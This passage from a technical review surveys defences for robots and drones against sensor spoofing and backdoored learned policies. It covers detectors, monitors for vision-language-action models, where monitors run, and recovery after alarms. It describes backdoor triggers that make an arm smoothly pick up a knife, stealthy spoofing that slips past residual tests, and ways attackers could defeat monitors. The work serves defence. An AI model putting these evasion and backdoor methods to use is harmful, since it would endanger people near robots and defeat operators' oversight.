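Tian and colleagues measure the separation by scaling both zonotopes by the same factor until they just touch. Suppose the true readings lie within 2 m of one point and the false ones within 1 m of another. If the points are 1.5 m apart, the factor is 0.5, so the ranges overlap and a reading could belong to either. If a manoeuvre moves the points 6 m apart, the factor is 2 and the ranges are clearly separate. The drone chooses each command to increase this factor, within a fixed limit on the command's size.

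The attacker in this model knows the drone's equations, control law and alarm threshold, but calculates the commands from the control law rather than reading them. The additional commands are not part of that law, so the false readings do not show the correct response to them. An attacker who could read the actual commands would not have this weakness. The method also depends on the trusted sensors, because the drone has no other evidence of its true response.

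Tian and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The drone flew a helix with a radius of 80 m, using satellite positioning, a lidar (a laser range finder), an inertial unit and a barometer. The attack falsified the satellite and lidar readings together, pushing the drone visibly off its path without triggering a chi-square detector set at a 5% significance level. The drone then had 50 steps of 0.1 seconds to expose the falsified sensors.

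| Attack strength | Satellite positioning exposed | Lidar exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | After 1.7 s | After 4.6 s |
| 0.9 | After 0.7 s | After 1.4 s |

The stronger attack was easier to detect. In the weaker attack, the drone did not identify the false lidar until step 46 of 50, so a slightly weaker attack might have gone undetected.

The manoeuvres were substantial, with up to 2 m/s² of additional acceleration allowed in each direction. A drone has to tilt about 12 degrees to accelerate horizontally at that rate. If it did so in one direction for all five seconds and nothing counteracted it, it would travel 25 m. Tian and colleagues calculated that a limit below 1.47 m/s² could not guarantee separation in advance and that one above 2.94 m/s² could, so their limit lay between the two. They do not report how far the manoeuvres took the drone off its path, or how often the method would wrongly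 flag an uncompromised sensor.

The simulation also made the problem easier in two ways. First, the drone trusted its inertial unit, which measured velocity directly with a noise of 0.08 m/s. A real unit measures acceleration and rotation, and a velocity calculated from those measurements drifts over time. Sound can also falsify its readings. Second, the drone began the manoeuvres at 60 seconds, the moment the attack started, because its detector indicated suspicious behaviour. An attack that raises no alarm may give no such cue, so a real drone might have to carry out the manoeuvres at regular intervals, which would use more time and battery charge.

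### Watching for slow drift

A detector can also look for small errors that grow over several seconds, which requires no additional commands. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* describes one that runs outside the drone's flight software and uses only its standard telemetry. At each step, it predicts the next state with a simplified model and measures the difference between the prediction and the reported state. It averages these differences over a sliding window and issues a warning when the average exceeds

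*T* = *μ* + 2.5*σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that average in normal flight. With the published values of 0.016 and 0.006, the threshold is 0.031. The number has no simple unit, because the state combines positions, speeds and angles.

In simulated flights with the PX4 autopilot, the researchers either added a slowly growing error to the inertial sensors or delayed the control loop by small, irregular amounts. The detector warned of the sensor error an average of 6.8 seconds before visible instability, and of the delays an average of 5.1 seconds before. When it warned of the sensor error, the median position error was still below 0.12 m. Warnings this early would give a drone time to slow down or land.

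The paper's timings are not entirely consistent. According to the introduction, its detector warned of the sensor error at about 12 seconds, while an ordinary residual detector reacted at about 40 seconds, after a clear tracking error had appeared. That lead of about 28 seconds is much longer than the 6.8 seconds in the results. The paper's detector gave no false warnings, but the test included only 20 normal flights.

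Comparing over a longer period reveals slower drifts but delays the warning, by up to an hour for the RAVEN II's slow check. It also requires a model that stays accurate for longer. The drone detector also has a tolerance, and gives no warning if an attack keeps the average below 0.031. The researchers tested errors that kept growing, but not an attack designed to stop growing just below that level.

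## When a learned policy chooses the motion

The 2018 drone monitor could predict how a drone would respond to a target because the drone's controller followed a fixed rule. Many newer robots instead use a learned policy, a neural network that turns observations into actions, to decide where the arm or drone goes next. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that works from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the pot". Some of the earlier checks still work on these robots, but others need to be replaced.

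### What survives the change of controller

A control invariant predicts both how the body will respond to a command and which command the controller should issue. The body's response depends on mass, inertia and friction, which don't change when a neural network replaces the old control program. Dynamics models and the momentum observer therefore still work, provided the monitor can read the commands.

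Many learned policies also leave the fastest part of the control to conventional software. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) simulates a drone whose network chooses only a target velocity, while conventional controllers compute the tilt and thrust. Engineers can still fit a control invariant to that lower control loop, using the network's target velocity as the input.

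Predicting which command the network should issue is much harder. The output of a vision-language-action model depends on every pixel, and many such models draw random numbers as they plan, so the same scene can produce different plans, several of which may be right. Suppose a cup stands in the arm's way, and half of the valid runs pass 10 cm to its left and half 10 cm to its right. The average path goes through the cup, and every valid run is 10 cm from that average, so a threshold wide enough to accept the valid runs would also accept a collision.

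A second copy of the policy can predict the command exactly if it receives the same images and the same random numbers. Comparing the prediction with the command would reveal whether someone altered the command after the policy issued it. But if the policy contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training and can trigger later, the copy contains it too. Both copies will also make the same mistake if they receive the same false image.

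### A smooth reach for the wrong object

Suppose an arm has to pick up a carrot 0.5 m from its base, 20 degrees to the left of the gripper. A knife lies at the same distance, 20 degrees to the right, and a hijacked policy sends the arm to the knife instead. The base joint turns 20 degrees in two seconds, peaking at about 16 degrees per second, though its limit might be 150. The torque is the same size as for the carrot, but in the opposite direction. The arm goes where the policy sends it, so the residual stays near zero even though the gripper ends up 34 cm from the carrot.

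The path check on the ABB arm would detect this if the carrot always lay in the same place. A learned policy is useful when the carrot can lie anywhere, but then there is no stored path to compare the motion with. The monitor could instead locate the carrot with a separate camera and recognition program, and test whether the gripper approaches it. Halfway through the false movement, the gripper's distance from the carrot has grown from 17 cm to 26 cm. But a policy that is not under attack might also move the gripper away from the carrot, for example to clear the knife out of the way first.

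Researchers have carried out this kind of attack on real hardware. In a demonstration in *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, an arm that should have put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) that such motion can pass checks on joint, torque and force limits. Their examples include dropping a workpiece smoothly and inserting a battery the wrong way round. The limits still restrict the attacker, because an industrial arm may clip or reject a movement that exceeds them.

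### Comparing each plan with the previous one

Many policies plan several steps ahead. At each decision, the policy might output 16 actions, of which the robot carries out the first 8 before the policy plans again from a new image. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same stretch of time, so a monitor can compare them. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called STAC that does this in four steps:

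1. It samples a batch of plans at each decision, not just one.
2. It measures the statistical distance *D* between the old and new batches over the actions they share.
3. It adds up the distances as the run continues: *η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ.
4. It raises an alarm when *η* exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

Comparing batches of plans allows for a policy that has several good options. If half of the old plans go left round the cup and half go right, and the new plans divide the same way, the distance between the batches is small, even though a single plan from each could differ completely. Unlike CUSUM, the sum subtracts no allowance, so it keeps growing in normal operation. A legitimate task that takes much longer than the calibration runs could therefore trigger an alarm.

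In a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs. Its false-alarm rate was 7% when the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions, whereas three monitors that compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successes flagged every successful run with such boxes.

STAC is much weaker when a policy fails while its planned actions stay consistent over time. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of them. Agia therefore runs it alongside a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Together they caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

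The hijacked arm would probably pass STAC, since each new plan continues the same reach for the knife. The vision-language model might detect that the arm is reaching for the wrong object, but one such model took 14 seconds on average to respond, and the reach takes two. STAC also may not work as well on every type of policy. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested STAC on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and it ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance (AUC 0.48).

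### Comparing images, joint readings and actions

A policy can also go wrong because its inputs are false or out of date. If the joints have moved but the camera image has not changed, the policy is planning from an old scene. A still image alone would not prove this, because the robot may have paused. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a monitor that compares the images with the joint readings and actions:

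1. It uses the joint angles and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in each camera image and which way it should move.
2. It finds the gripper in the actual image and compares its position and movement with the prediction.
3. It checks how old the image is, whether it repeats an earlier one, and whether the joints moved as the actions required.
4. It combines these results into a risk score and uses the pattern of mismatches to identify the likely disturbance.
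5. If it can correct the problem, it may give the policy a repaired image, and it checks the resulting plan before the robot acts on it. If the image has frozen, it stops the arm.

Suppose the gripper moves sideways at 0.1 m/s, 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels. It should cross the image at 50 pixels per second. At ten frames per second, a three-frame delay puts it 15 pixels behind its predicted position, which is easy to measure if the camera's calibration is accurate.

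The tests used π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on 40 tasks in LIBERO, a simulator for robot manipulation. Each figure in the table is the share of 2,000 runs in which the robot completed its task.

| Protection | No disturbance | Gradually altered plans | Images three frames late | Pattern over part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| Smoothing the actions | 82.2% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 30.9% |
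| Replanning more often | 91.7% | 89.9% | 70.7% | 32.4% |
| Stopping for old or repeated images | 93.1% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 93.8% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 90.3% |

Replanning more often works almost as well as the full system against altered plans and is much simpler. The full system has a large advantage only when the images are wrong. The researchers also froze the camera image partway through each of 2,000 runs. The robot stopped safely every time, taking two small steps on average after detection. Without the stopping procedure, it continued for 259 actions.

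The results don't include a false-alarm rate. The success rate without a disturbance did not fall, so unnecessary interventions cannot have ruined many tasks, but the monitor may still have intervened unnecessarily in runs that succeeded. The repair for a patterned image also relies on a clean view from the start of the run, which an attacker might not allow. The monitor relies mainly on the geometry of the arm and camera, which should help it with new tasks, but the tests didn't include any.

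This check would not stop the reach for the knife, because the camera shows the gripper moving right, and the joint readings and the policy's actions agree. The check can expose false inputs and some altered plans, but a policy with the wrong goal can satisfy all three comparisons.

### Signals inside the network

A vision-language-action model converts pieces of the image and instruction into lists of numbers called tokens, then passes them through a series of layers that turn them into an action. The numbers at each layer are called activations. A monitor can read them with little extra computation because the policy already calculates them.

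Bhardwaj and colleagues use them to estimate how much of the task remains. They label each moment of a successful run with *ζ* = 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the time so far and *T* the length of the run, so *ζ* falls from 1 to 0. They then fit a linear formula that estimates *ζ* from the activations *z* of one layer, and compare the estimate with the usual schedule:

*ζ̂* = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*,  *s* = *ζ̂* − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

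Here *w* and *b* are the fitted weights, and *μ* is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, 40% of the task should remain after 12 seconds. If the estimate from the activations is 70%, the score *s* is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

They tested this on 600 runs of π0.5, half of them failures, in another simulator, VLABench. The progress monitor's AUC for whole runs was 0.91, against 0.93 for SAFE, a monitor that also needs failed runs for training. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the progress monitor had caught 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. Its warnings therefore often come too late to prevent a failure, although each calculation takes only 0.026 ms.

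The researchers trained the monitors on three of the six tasks and tested them on the other three, in every possible combination. The progress monitor's AUC was 0.90 on unfamiliar tasks, barely different from its AUC on familiar ones. For three monitors that measure how unusual the observations or activations are, AUC fell from between 0.87 and 0.90 on familiar tasks to between 0.63 and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

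On a real Franka arm, the progress monitor's AUC for individual moments was 0.78 when its training included all six tasks and 0.81 on tasks left out of its training. For pouring coffee beans, however, it was 0.26 when the training included that task and 0.84 when it did not. Each task had only 20 test runs, so the results for single tasks are very uncertain. The researchers had trained the policy on all six tasks, so the left-out tasks were new only to the monitor.

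Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a small recurrent network on the activations from both successful and failed runs. Each run has only one label, although most of a failed run may be normal. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and drops it at the end, labelling every moment as a failure would teach the monitor that a good grasp is suspicious. Their training method instead requires two things:

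- The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin.
- Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise must exceed the average before it.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the monitor detects and the share of successful runs it does not flag. The last two columns are for SAFE.

| Policy and setting | New monitor, familiar tasks | New monitor, unfamiliar tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, unfamiliar tasks |
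|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 85% | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| π0, LIBERO | 89% | 89% | 87% | 80% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 86% | 71% | 79% | 64% |
| π0.5, xArm 6 with cubes | 97% | 91% | 99% | 80% |
| π0.5, xArm 6 in a toy kitchen | 97% | 97% | 78% | 88% |

Park and colleagues averaged these figures over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. For a robot that repeats a one-minute task all day, these rates would mean roughly 9 to 15 false alarms an hour, more than most alarm budgets would allow.

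### What a calibrated threshold promises

Engineers can set the thresholds for these monitors using only successful runs. Conformal prediction limits the false-alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of the 19. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The probability that it ranks first and triggers a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20.

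The guarantee covers only false alarms. Agia notes that a guarantee of catching failures would also need data from failed runs, and for attacks it would need data from attacks similar to future ones. The false-alarm guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, as they do with a new task. Suppose the progress monitor expects a 20-second task and the robot gets a 40-second one. After 12 seconds, 70% of the new task remains, so the score is again 0.3, even though nothing is wrong.

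*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, by Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), describes a monitor that treats any large visual difference from normal runs as an anomaly. They tested it on a Kinova arm reaching for a door handle and an xArm 6 placing an object in a bowl. The monitor raised the success rate when people interfered or the arm left its path, but the robot sometimes started a recovery when it could have continued.

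### Telling an attack from a failure or a new task

A failure monitor predicts whether the robot will complete its task, whereas an attack monitor has to detect interference. If an uncompromised policy fumbles the carrot, a failure alarm is correct but an attack alarm is false. If a hijacked policy picks up the knife smoothly, a monitor that looks for erratic movement or stalling may miss the attack. The two alarms call for different responses, because retrying may correct a fumble but may also trigger a backdoor again.

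No test of STAC, the progress monitor or the monitor by Park and colleagues included an attack. *TMT* fills part of this gap by testing several failure and anomaly monitors on backdoors. It also presents its own detector, which learns from attack-free runs of the suspect policy and needs no clean copy of it.

The detector has two parts. One checks the tokens that enter the network:

*s* = ‖*X* + *f*(*X*, *c*)‖² / *n*

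*X* contains the tokens, *n* is the number of values in *X*, and *c* is the average token from the previous decision. Training makes *f* approximately equal to −*X* for normal tokens, so *s* is small for them and larger for unfamiliar ones.

The other part predicts how the activations will change between two neighbouring layers and compares the prediction with the actual change. The difference is a residual like those for drones and arms, but it is computed across layers instead of over time. The detector raises an alarm if either part exceeds its threshold.

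The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on ten long tasks in LIBERO. The detectors learned from three tasks and monitored the other seven. The table covers an attack that redirects the robot to the wrong object, like the reach for the knife. The rates are calculated over whole runs. The "familiar" columns come from a separate test in which the detectors learned from every task.

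| Detector | Attacks caught, familiar | False alarms, familiar | Attacks caught, unfamiliar | False alarms, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| RND | 85.8% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 37.4% |
| LogpZO | 99.6% | 11.6% | 0.3% | 41.4% |
| FIPER | 69.6% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| ReDiffuser | 69.0% | 4.4% | 15.1% | 0.3% |
| Deep SVDD | 61.8% | 4.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The other five are failure or anomaly monitors, and they caught most of these attacks on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, RND and LogpZO raised more alarms on legitimate runs than on attacked ones. RND's AUC was 0.19, so it usually ranked a legitimate run of a new task as more suspicious than an attacked run. Deep SVDD flagged exactly three-sevenths of both the attacked and the legitimate runs, which suggests it flagged every run of three of the seven tasks.

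The new detector kept most of its detection rate, but its false-alarm rate rose about fourteenfold. It did better on the other two attacks. It caught every run in which the attack disrupted the task, with false alarms in 0.57% of honest runs. When the attack made the gripper open too early, the detector caught 73.6% of runs and raised no false alarms. However, the alarm came on average nearly six decisions after the attack began, by which time the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

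Failure monitors sometimes did well on other policies. With π0.5, FIPER caught 86.7% of the wrong-object attacks on unfamiliar tasks and the new detector caught 87.7%, but FIPER raised false alarms in 8% of honest runs while the new detector raised none. On a real WidowX arm, the new detector and RND both caught every attack on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm, although RND had failed almost completely in the main simulation. The percentages suggest about 60 honest runs on the real arm, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%.

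A more serious limitation is that the detector selects which pair of layers to monitor after it has flagged an attack on a familiar task. The tests on unfamiliar tasks therefore measure how well it recognises a backdoor that has already acted once. Before that first detection, it would probably have to rely on the token check, which on its own caught 0.57% of the wrong-object attacks and 15.2% of the early gripper openings on unfamiliar tasks.

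The tests also provide little evidence about how well a detector distinguishes attacks from failures that happen without one. When not under attack, the policies completed 94–95% of their tasks, so a detector could raise an alarm for every one of these failures and still have a low false-alarm rate. A fairer test would compare attacks with an equal number of failures without an attack, on tasks that are new to the monitor.

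### Cleaning the image before the policy receives it

Zhang and colleagues tried to neutralise a backdoor's trigger instead of stopping the robot. They studied two industrial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. Their defence uses clean demonstrations to identify the parts of the camera image that matter for the task. It then looks for other areas that strongly influence the policy and alters them before the policy receives the image.

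With the defence in place, the robot completed a sorting task in all five runs with the trigger present, and the attack succeeded in one. In that run, the robot may have carried out the attacker's movement and still finished the task. Retraining the policy on additional clean data was much less effective. The attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, and the robot completed none of the tasks.

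Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but it reports the effect on production. On a small computer of the kind a factory might attach to an arm, the robot completed 29 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 32 without it. On a powerful graphics card, it completed 32 with the defence and 31 without it.

The defence depends on a clear division between the task and its background. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a trigger on the workpiece or in the written instruction. It could also make the robot less safe by filtering out a legitimate change in the background that the policy might need to respond to, such as a person's hand reaching into the scene.

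*TMT* had more success with a different kind of retraining, which teaches the policy to act on triggered images as it does on clean ones. Task success under attack rose from below 1% to between 92% and 96%. But the retraining requires images that contain the trigger, so the defender must already have found it.

### Learned navigation with false positions

False sensor readings can also mislead an uncompromised policy. The network in Panda's simulated drone receives estimates of the drone's position and speed, and the positions of its goal and the nearest moving obstacle. A Kalman filter produces the estimates from satellite position readings and inertial measurements. The simulated attack falsified the satellite readings by amounts small enough to keep the filter's residuals mostly within their normal range.

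Mission success fell from about 98% to 28–29%, and the median collision rate rose from 2% to 70–72%. Four detectors that examined the filter's residuals, including a chi-square test and CUSUM, did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56. The same detectors caught cruder, wave-shaped attacks almost perfectly. Two neural networks that monitored the estimated flight path raised alarms in only 10–15% of the attacked flights, and a third monitor did so in about 20%.

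Part of the danger is that the network receives each obstacle's position relative to the drone's estimated position. If the estimate is wrong by 1 m, the obstacle appears 1 m from its true position, and a planned clearance of 0.5 m can become a collision. The residual test runs before the network acts and applies the same tolerance however close the obstacle is. A sensor on the drone that measured the distance to the obstacle directly would avoid this position error.

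The study's results show that a policy's sensitivity to position errors matters as well as the size of the errors. Engineers can measure this sensitivity before deployment by adding errors that the detector would tolerate and counting the collisions. The results don't show that learned navigation is more fragile than conventional navigation, because the study used one policy in one simulator and a conventional program that relied on the same false positions could also hit obstacles.

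### Training a policy to tolerate false sensors

If a detector cannot catch small falsifications, an alternative is to train the policy to fly safely despite them. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, did this for a simulated quadcopter. Two of them had worked on *Out of Control*, the 2019 study of undetected attacks on drones and rovers. Their new method trains the policy in two stages:

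1. In the simulator, a teacher network receives the drone's state together with the truth about the attack, including which sensor is false and by how much. It condenses this into a short internal description of the drone's state, and the control policy learns to fly from that description.
2. A student network learns to produce the same description from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone. In flight, it replaces the teacher, and the control policy stays the same.

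The history helps because falsified readings from one sensor often disagree with the motion the other sensors measure. The policy's success rate ranged from 83% to 94%, depending on which of five sensors the attack falsified, and the drone never crashed. A policy trained against a simulated adversary succeeded in 78–92% of missions, also without crashing. When small GPS errors built up gradually, the new policy succeeded in 80.7% of missions and the older one in 63.2%.

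Success meant finishing within 5 m of the goal, which may be enough for a survey flight but not for a delivery to a balcony. The gradual attacks also followed fixed patterns, such as a steady increase, so the 80.7% does not show how a tolerant policy would cope with attacks like Panda's, which took the policy's weaknesses into account.

The training carried over only partly to new kinds of attack. A policy trained on false GPS data succeeded in 60% of missions with false gyroscope data, and in 50% when the accelerometer data was also false. A policy trained on false gyroscope data succeeded in 70% of missions with false GPS data, and in 55% when the accelerometer data was also false. The older method succeeded in at most 5% of missions in any of these tests. All the results come from one simulated vehicle, and Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot compromise the motors or the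 onboard software.

A tolerant policy avoids the interruptions that false alarms cause, but it can also hide an attack. If the drone completes its mission despite a false GPS signal, its operator may send the next drone along the same route. The student network estimates which type of attack is under way, so engineers could use that output to warn the operator. They would have to set a threshold and measure the false-alarm rate, as with any other detector.

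## Where the monitor runs and what the robot does after an alarm

A drone with an attack-tolerant policy may be able to finish its flight without an alarm. Most other robots need a monitor that the attacker cannot switch off and a response that does less harm than the attack.

### Four places to run the check

The monitor can run in the control program, in the operating system or firmware beneath it, on the board that drives the motors, or on a separate computer.

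| Place | What the monitor sees | Who can disable or deceive it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | Targets, readings, commands and internal variables | Anyone who can alter the program, or falsify enough sensors | A fraction of a control cycle |
| Kernel or firmware | Readings and commands on their way to and from the devices | Anyone with kernel privileges or a way to install altered firmware | A fraction of a control cycle |
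| Motor interface board | Final commands and encoder signals | Anyone who can reprogram the board or falsify the encoders | Under one cycle, if the processor is fast enough |
| Separate computer | Network messages and its own sensors | Anyone who takes over that computer or blinds its sensors | Often tens or hundreds of milliseconds |

Choi, Kate and colleagues, whose group built the 2018 drone monitor, put the check for a later system inside the control program, directly after the code that reads the sensors (*Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, 2020). On a 3DR Solo drone, which has 2.5 ms for each control cycle, checking all the sensors raised processor use from 63.3% to 68.9% of the cycle, an increase of about 0.14 ms. They assume that other security measures keep attackers out of the control program. An attacker who got in could delete the check,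 or change a command between the check and its use.

A monitor can run in the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. There it can survive a takeover of the control program, as long as the kernel keeps the monitor separate from that program. A monitor in firmware lacks this protection if the firmware is a single program that includes the controller, as it often is on small drones.

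The motor interface board is the last point at which a monitor can block a command. A monitor there can stop a sudden jump, but it has no camera images or task plan, so it would not block a gentle movement to the wrong place.

A monitor on a separate computer is the hardest for an attacker inside the controller to reach, but it is often slower. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a picture every 33 ms, and the motion-sensor board on the industrial arm needed 250 ms for each calculation. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 12.5 cm during that calculation. The separate computer also needs its own connection to the brakes or the motor power, because a compromised controller could ignore a request to stop. A fast check beside the motors and a slower one with its own camera would each make up for many of the other's weaknesses.

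### Estimating the controller's state

A monitor on the network can also check whether the controller is following its own control law. A PID controller's command depends partly on a running total of past errors, which the monitor cannot read directly. Lesi and colleagues therefore estimate this total from the network messages with a Kalman filter, and use two more filters for the motor's speed and current. Their model of the controller on the motor testbed was

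*s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ + *e*ₖ,  *u*ₖ = 5.775 *s*ₖ + 3.725 *e*ₖ

where *e* is the target speed minus the reported speed, *s* the running total and *u* the command. If the total starts at zero and the error stays at 2, the first three commands should be 7.45, 19 and 30.55. If the third command is 40 instead, the controller's residual is 9.45. The motor responds to the 40 as its own model predicts, so a check on the motor alone would find nothing wrong.

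They also simulated a car's lane-keeping system, in which an attacker sent false steering commands ten times as often as the controller sent real ones. As the car left its lane, the residual for its motion stayed normal, but the controller's residual rose clearly.

On the testbed, the combination of residuals helped to locate the attack. The table shows the patterns when the motor had no load.

| Attack | Speed residual | Controller residual | Current residual |
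|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor's or actuator's own processor alters data | High | Normal | Normal |
| Another processor adds false speed readings | Normal | High | High |
| Controller's own processor alters data | Normal | High | Normal |
| Another processor adds false commands | High | High | High |

The first pattern does not show whether the sensor or the actuator is compromised. A load on the motor also changes some of the patterns, so the monitor needs the measured current to interpret them. The tests used one small motor and false values 10% away from the true ones. Like a path check, the method misses attacks that change the target before the monitor reads it.

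### Stopping, holding or continuing

An industrial arm can usually brake after an alarm. If its gripper moves at 1 m/s and slows at 5 m/s², it stops within 10 cm. But if the arm has pinned someone against a fixture, braking keeps the person trapped, and the arm should yield or back away instead. A warehouse vehicle can also brake, whereas a car in fast traffic may have to pull off the road before stopping.

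A drone can't stop safely by cutting its motors. From a height of 20 m, it would hit the ground two seconds later at about 20 m/s. Hovering is safe only with good sensors. If the GPS signal is false, a hovering drone drifts, like the one in the earlier example that moved 30 m in a minute. The right response therefore depends on which sensor is false, so the monitor has to identify that sensor first.

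If a surgical robot freezes while an instrument is holding tissue, the patient's breathing may pull the tissue against the instrument, and the surgeon may be unable to control bleeding while the robot's arm is locked. A brief hold with limited force, followed by manual control or a planned withdrawal of the instruments, may be safer than an immediate shutdown.

Some autopilots already have failsafes that land the drone or switch it to manual control, but Choi and colleagues point out that these still rely on whichever sensors are working. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues add in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2024) that an automatic landing can put a drone down in a dangerous place or where the attacker can seize it. The open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot also enforce limits such as a maximum altitude and a geofence, a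 virtual border the vehicle must not cross, but these limits also depend on correct position readings.

### Alarms that an attacker sets off

If a robot always stops after an alarm, an attacker can stop it by causing one. This takes less skill than a stealthy attack, because a crude false reading is enough. On a car's unauthenticated CAN bus, a few added messages might trigger the alarm. If a production line takes ten minutes to restart, six alarms an hour can keep it idle. If a delivery drone lands after every alarm, a thief could choose where to bring it down. Staff may also respond to repeated alarms by raising the threshold or turning the monitor off, which makes a later attack easier.

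Switching to a backup can also do harm. Suppose a loud sound disturbs a drone's gyroscopes enough to raise an alarm but not enough to crash the drone. If the monitor then rejects the gyroscopes and relies on a less accurate model, the switch may put the drone in more danger than the sound did.

Unnecessary recoveries delay missions. Dash and colleagues flew a simulated drone in a 15 km/h wind without attacks, with 20 missions for each method. Three methods that compared residuals with thresholds started a recovery in 15–20% of missions, which delayed the missions by more than 10% on average. The researchers' own system, DeLorean, makes a second check before starting a recovery. It started one in 5% of missions, with an average delay of about 1%. But that is one mission versus three or four, which is weak evidence of a difference. The tests also included only wind, and an attacker can choose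 a signal that passes both checks.

The robot can limit the damage by responding in stages. It can slow down first while an independent sensor checks the alarm, and stop only if the evidence persists or a collision is near. A real attack can continue for longer during this check, so the first stage has to be short on a fast robot. The robot should also wait before returning to normal. Choi and colleagues trust a sensor again only after its residual has stayed below a lower threshold for a set number of checks. Otherwise, an attacker could switch the robot back and forth between its normal and backup modes.

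### Replacing the corrupted sensor

DeLorean relies on an existing detector for the first alarm. It then works in four steps:

1. During normal operation, it records the vehicle's states in windows of 15–18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. After an alarm, it discards the current window and goes back to the previous one.
2. It looks for corrupted sensors by checking how much each state, such as position or roll angle, has changed over the last four time steps. If two successive changes both exceed the normal limit, it marks the sensor responsible for that state as corrupted.
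3. It runs a dynamics model forward from the last trusted state to the present, using the commands issued since then. The result replaces the corrupted readings.
4. It combines these predictions with live readings from the other sensors. A recovery controller then chooses commands that balance the error in the vehicle's path against the control effort.

The second step uses a factor graph, which breaks a large probability calculation into small ones. In simulation, it identified the corrupted sensors in 95% of cases on average, compared with 56–63% for the three methods based on residuals.

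The main comparison was with a recovery method that uses the same type of controller but ignores every sensor after an alarm. Each attack in the table affected one to five types of sensor on simulated vehicles.

| Sensor types attacked | Success with DeLorean | Success ignoring all sensors | Delay with DeLorean | Delay ignoring all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 2.4% | 14.5% |
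| 2 | 100% | 84% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% | 7.8% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

Diagnosis helps most when several good sensors remain, and has no effect when none remain. In a flight with false GPS and accelerometer readings, the method that ignored all sensors made a real drone climb to 18 m instead of 10 m and land 15 m from its destination. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 m of its path during take-off and landed it at the destination.

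Dash and colleagues tested DeLorean on three real drones and a rover, and counted a mission as a success if the vehicle finished within 10 m of its destination. Every mission succeeded when up to three types of sensor were under attack, and 80% succeeded when all five were. No vehicle crashed. The researchers assumed that the path had no obstacles and that each mission began outside the attacker's range, and they simulated the attacks in software.

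The GPS attacks shifted the position by 5–50 m, while the second step's limits for one drone's position were 3.4–5.2 m. The diagnosis results therefore provide little evidence about smaller shifts.

The recorded history can also contain false data. The researchers made each window long enough to detect a stealthy attack, but an attack can start near the end of one window and raise an alarm in the next. This happened in a simulated test, where an attack began at 10 seconds and the detector caught it at 25. By then, DeLorean had stored corrupted states as trustworthy. The drone still recovered, because the attack had moved it only 3.3 m off its path.

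### Why predictions become less accurate

A model can replace a sensor only for a limited time, because small errors add up. If a drone's estimate of its acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.05 m/s², its position estimate is wrong by 2.5 m after ten seconds and by 90 m after a minute. Gusts and a draining battery add further errors. Each reading from a trusted position sensor would correct part of the error.

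Yoon, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Resilient UAV*, analysed a drone that stops using GPS after an alarm and relies on its inertial sensors. These measure changes in motion, not position. The uncertainty in the drone's state then follows

*P*ₖ₊₁ = *A P*ₖ *A*ᵀ + *Σ*

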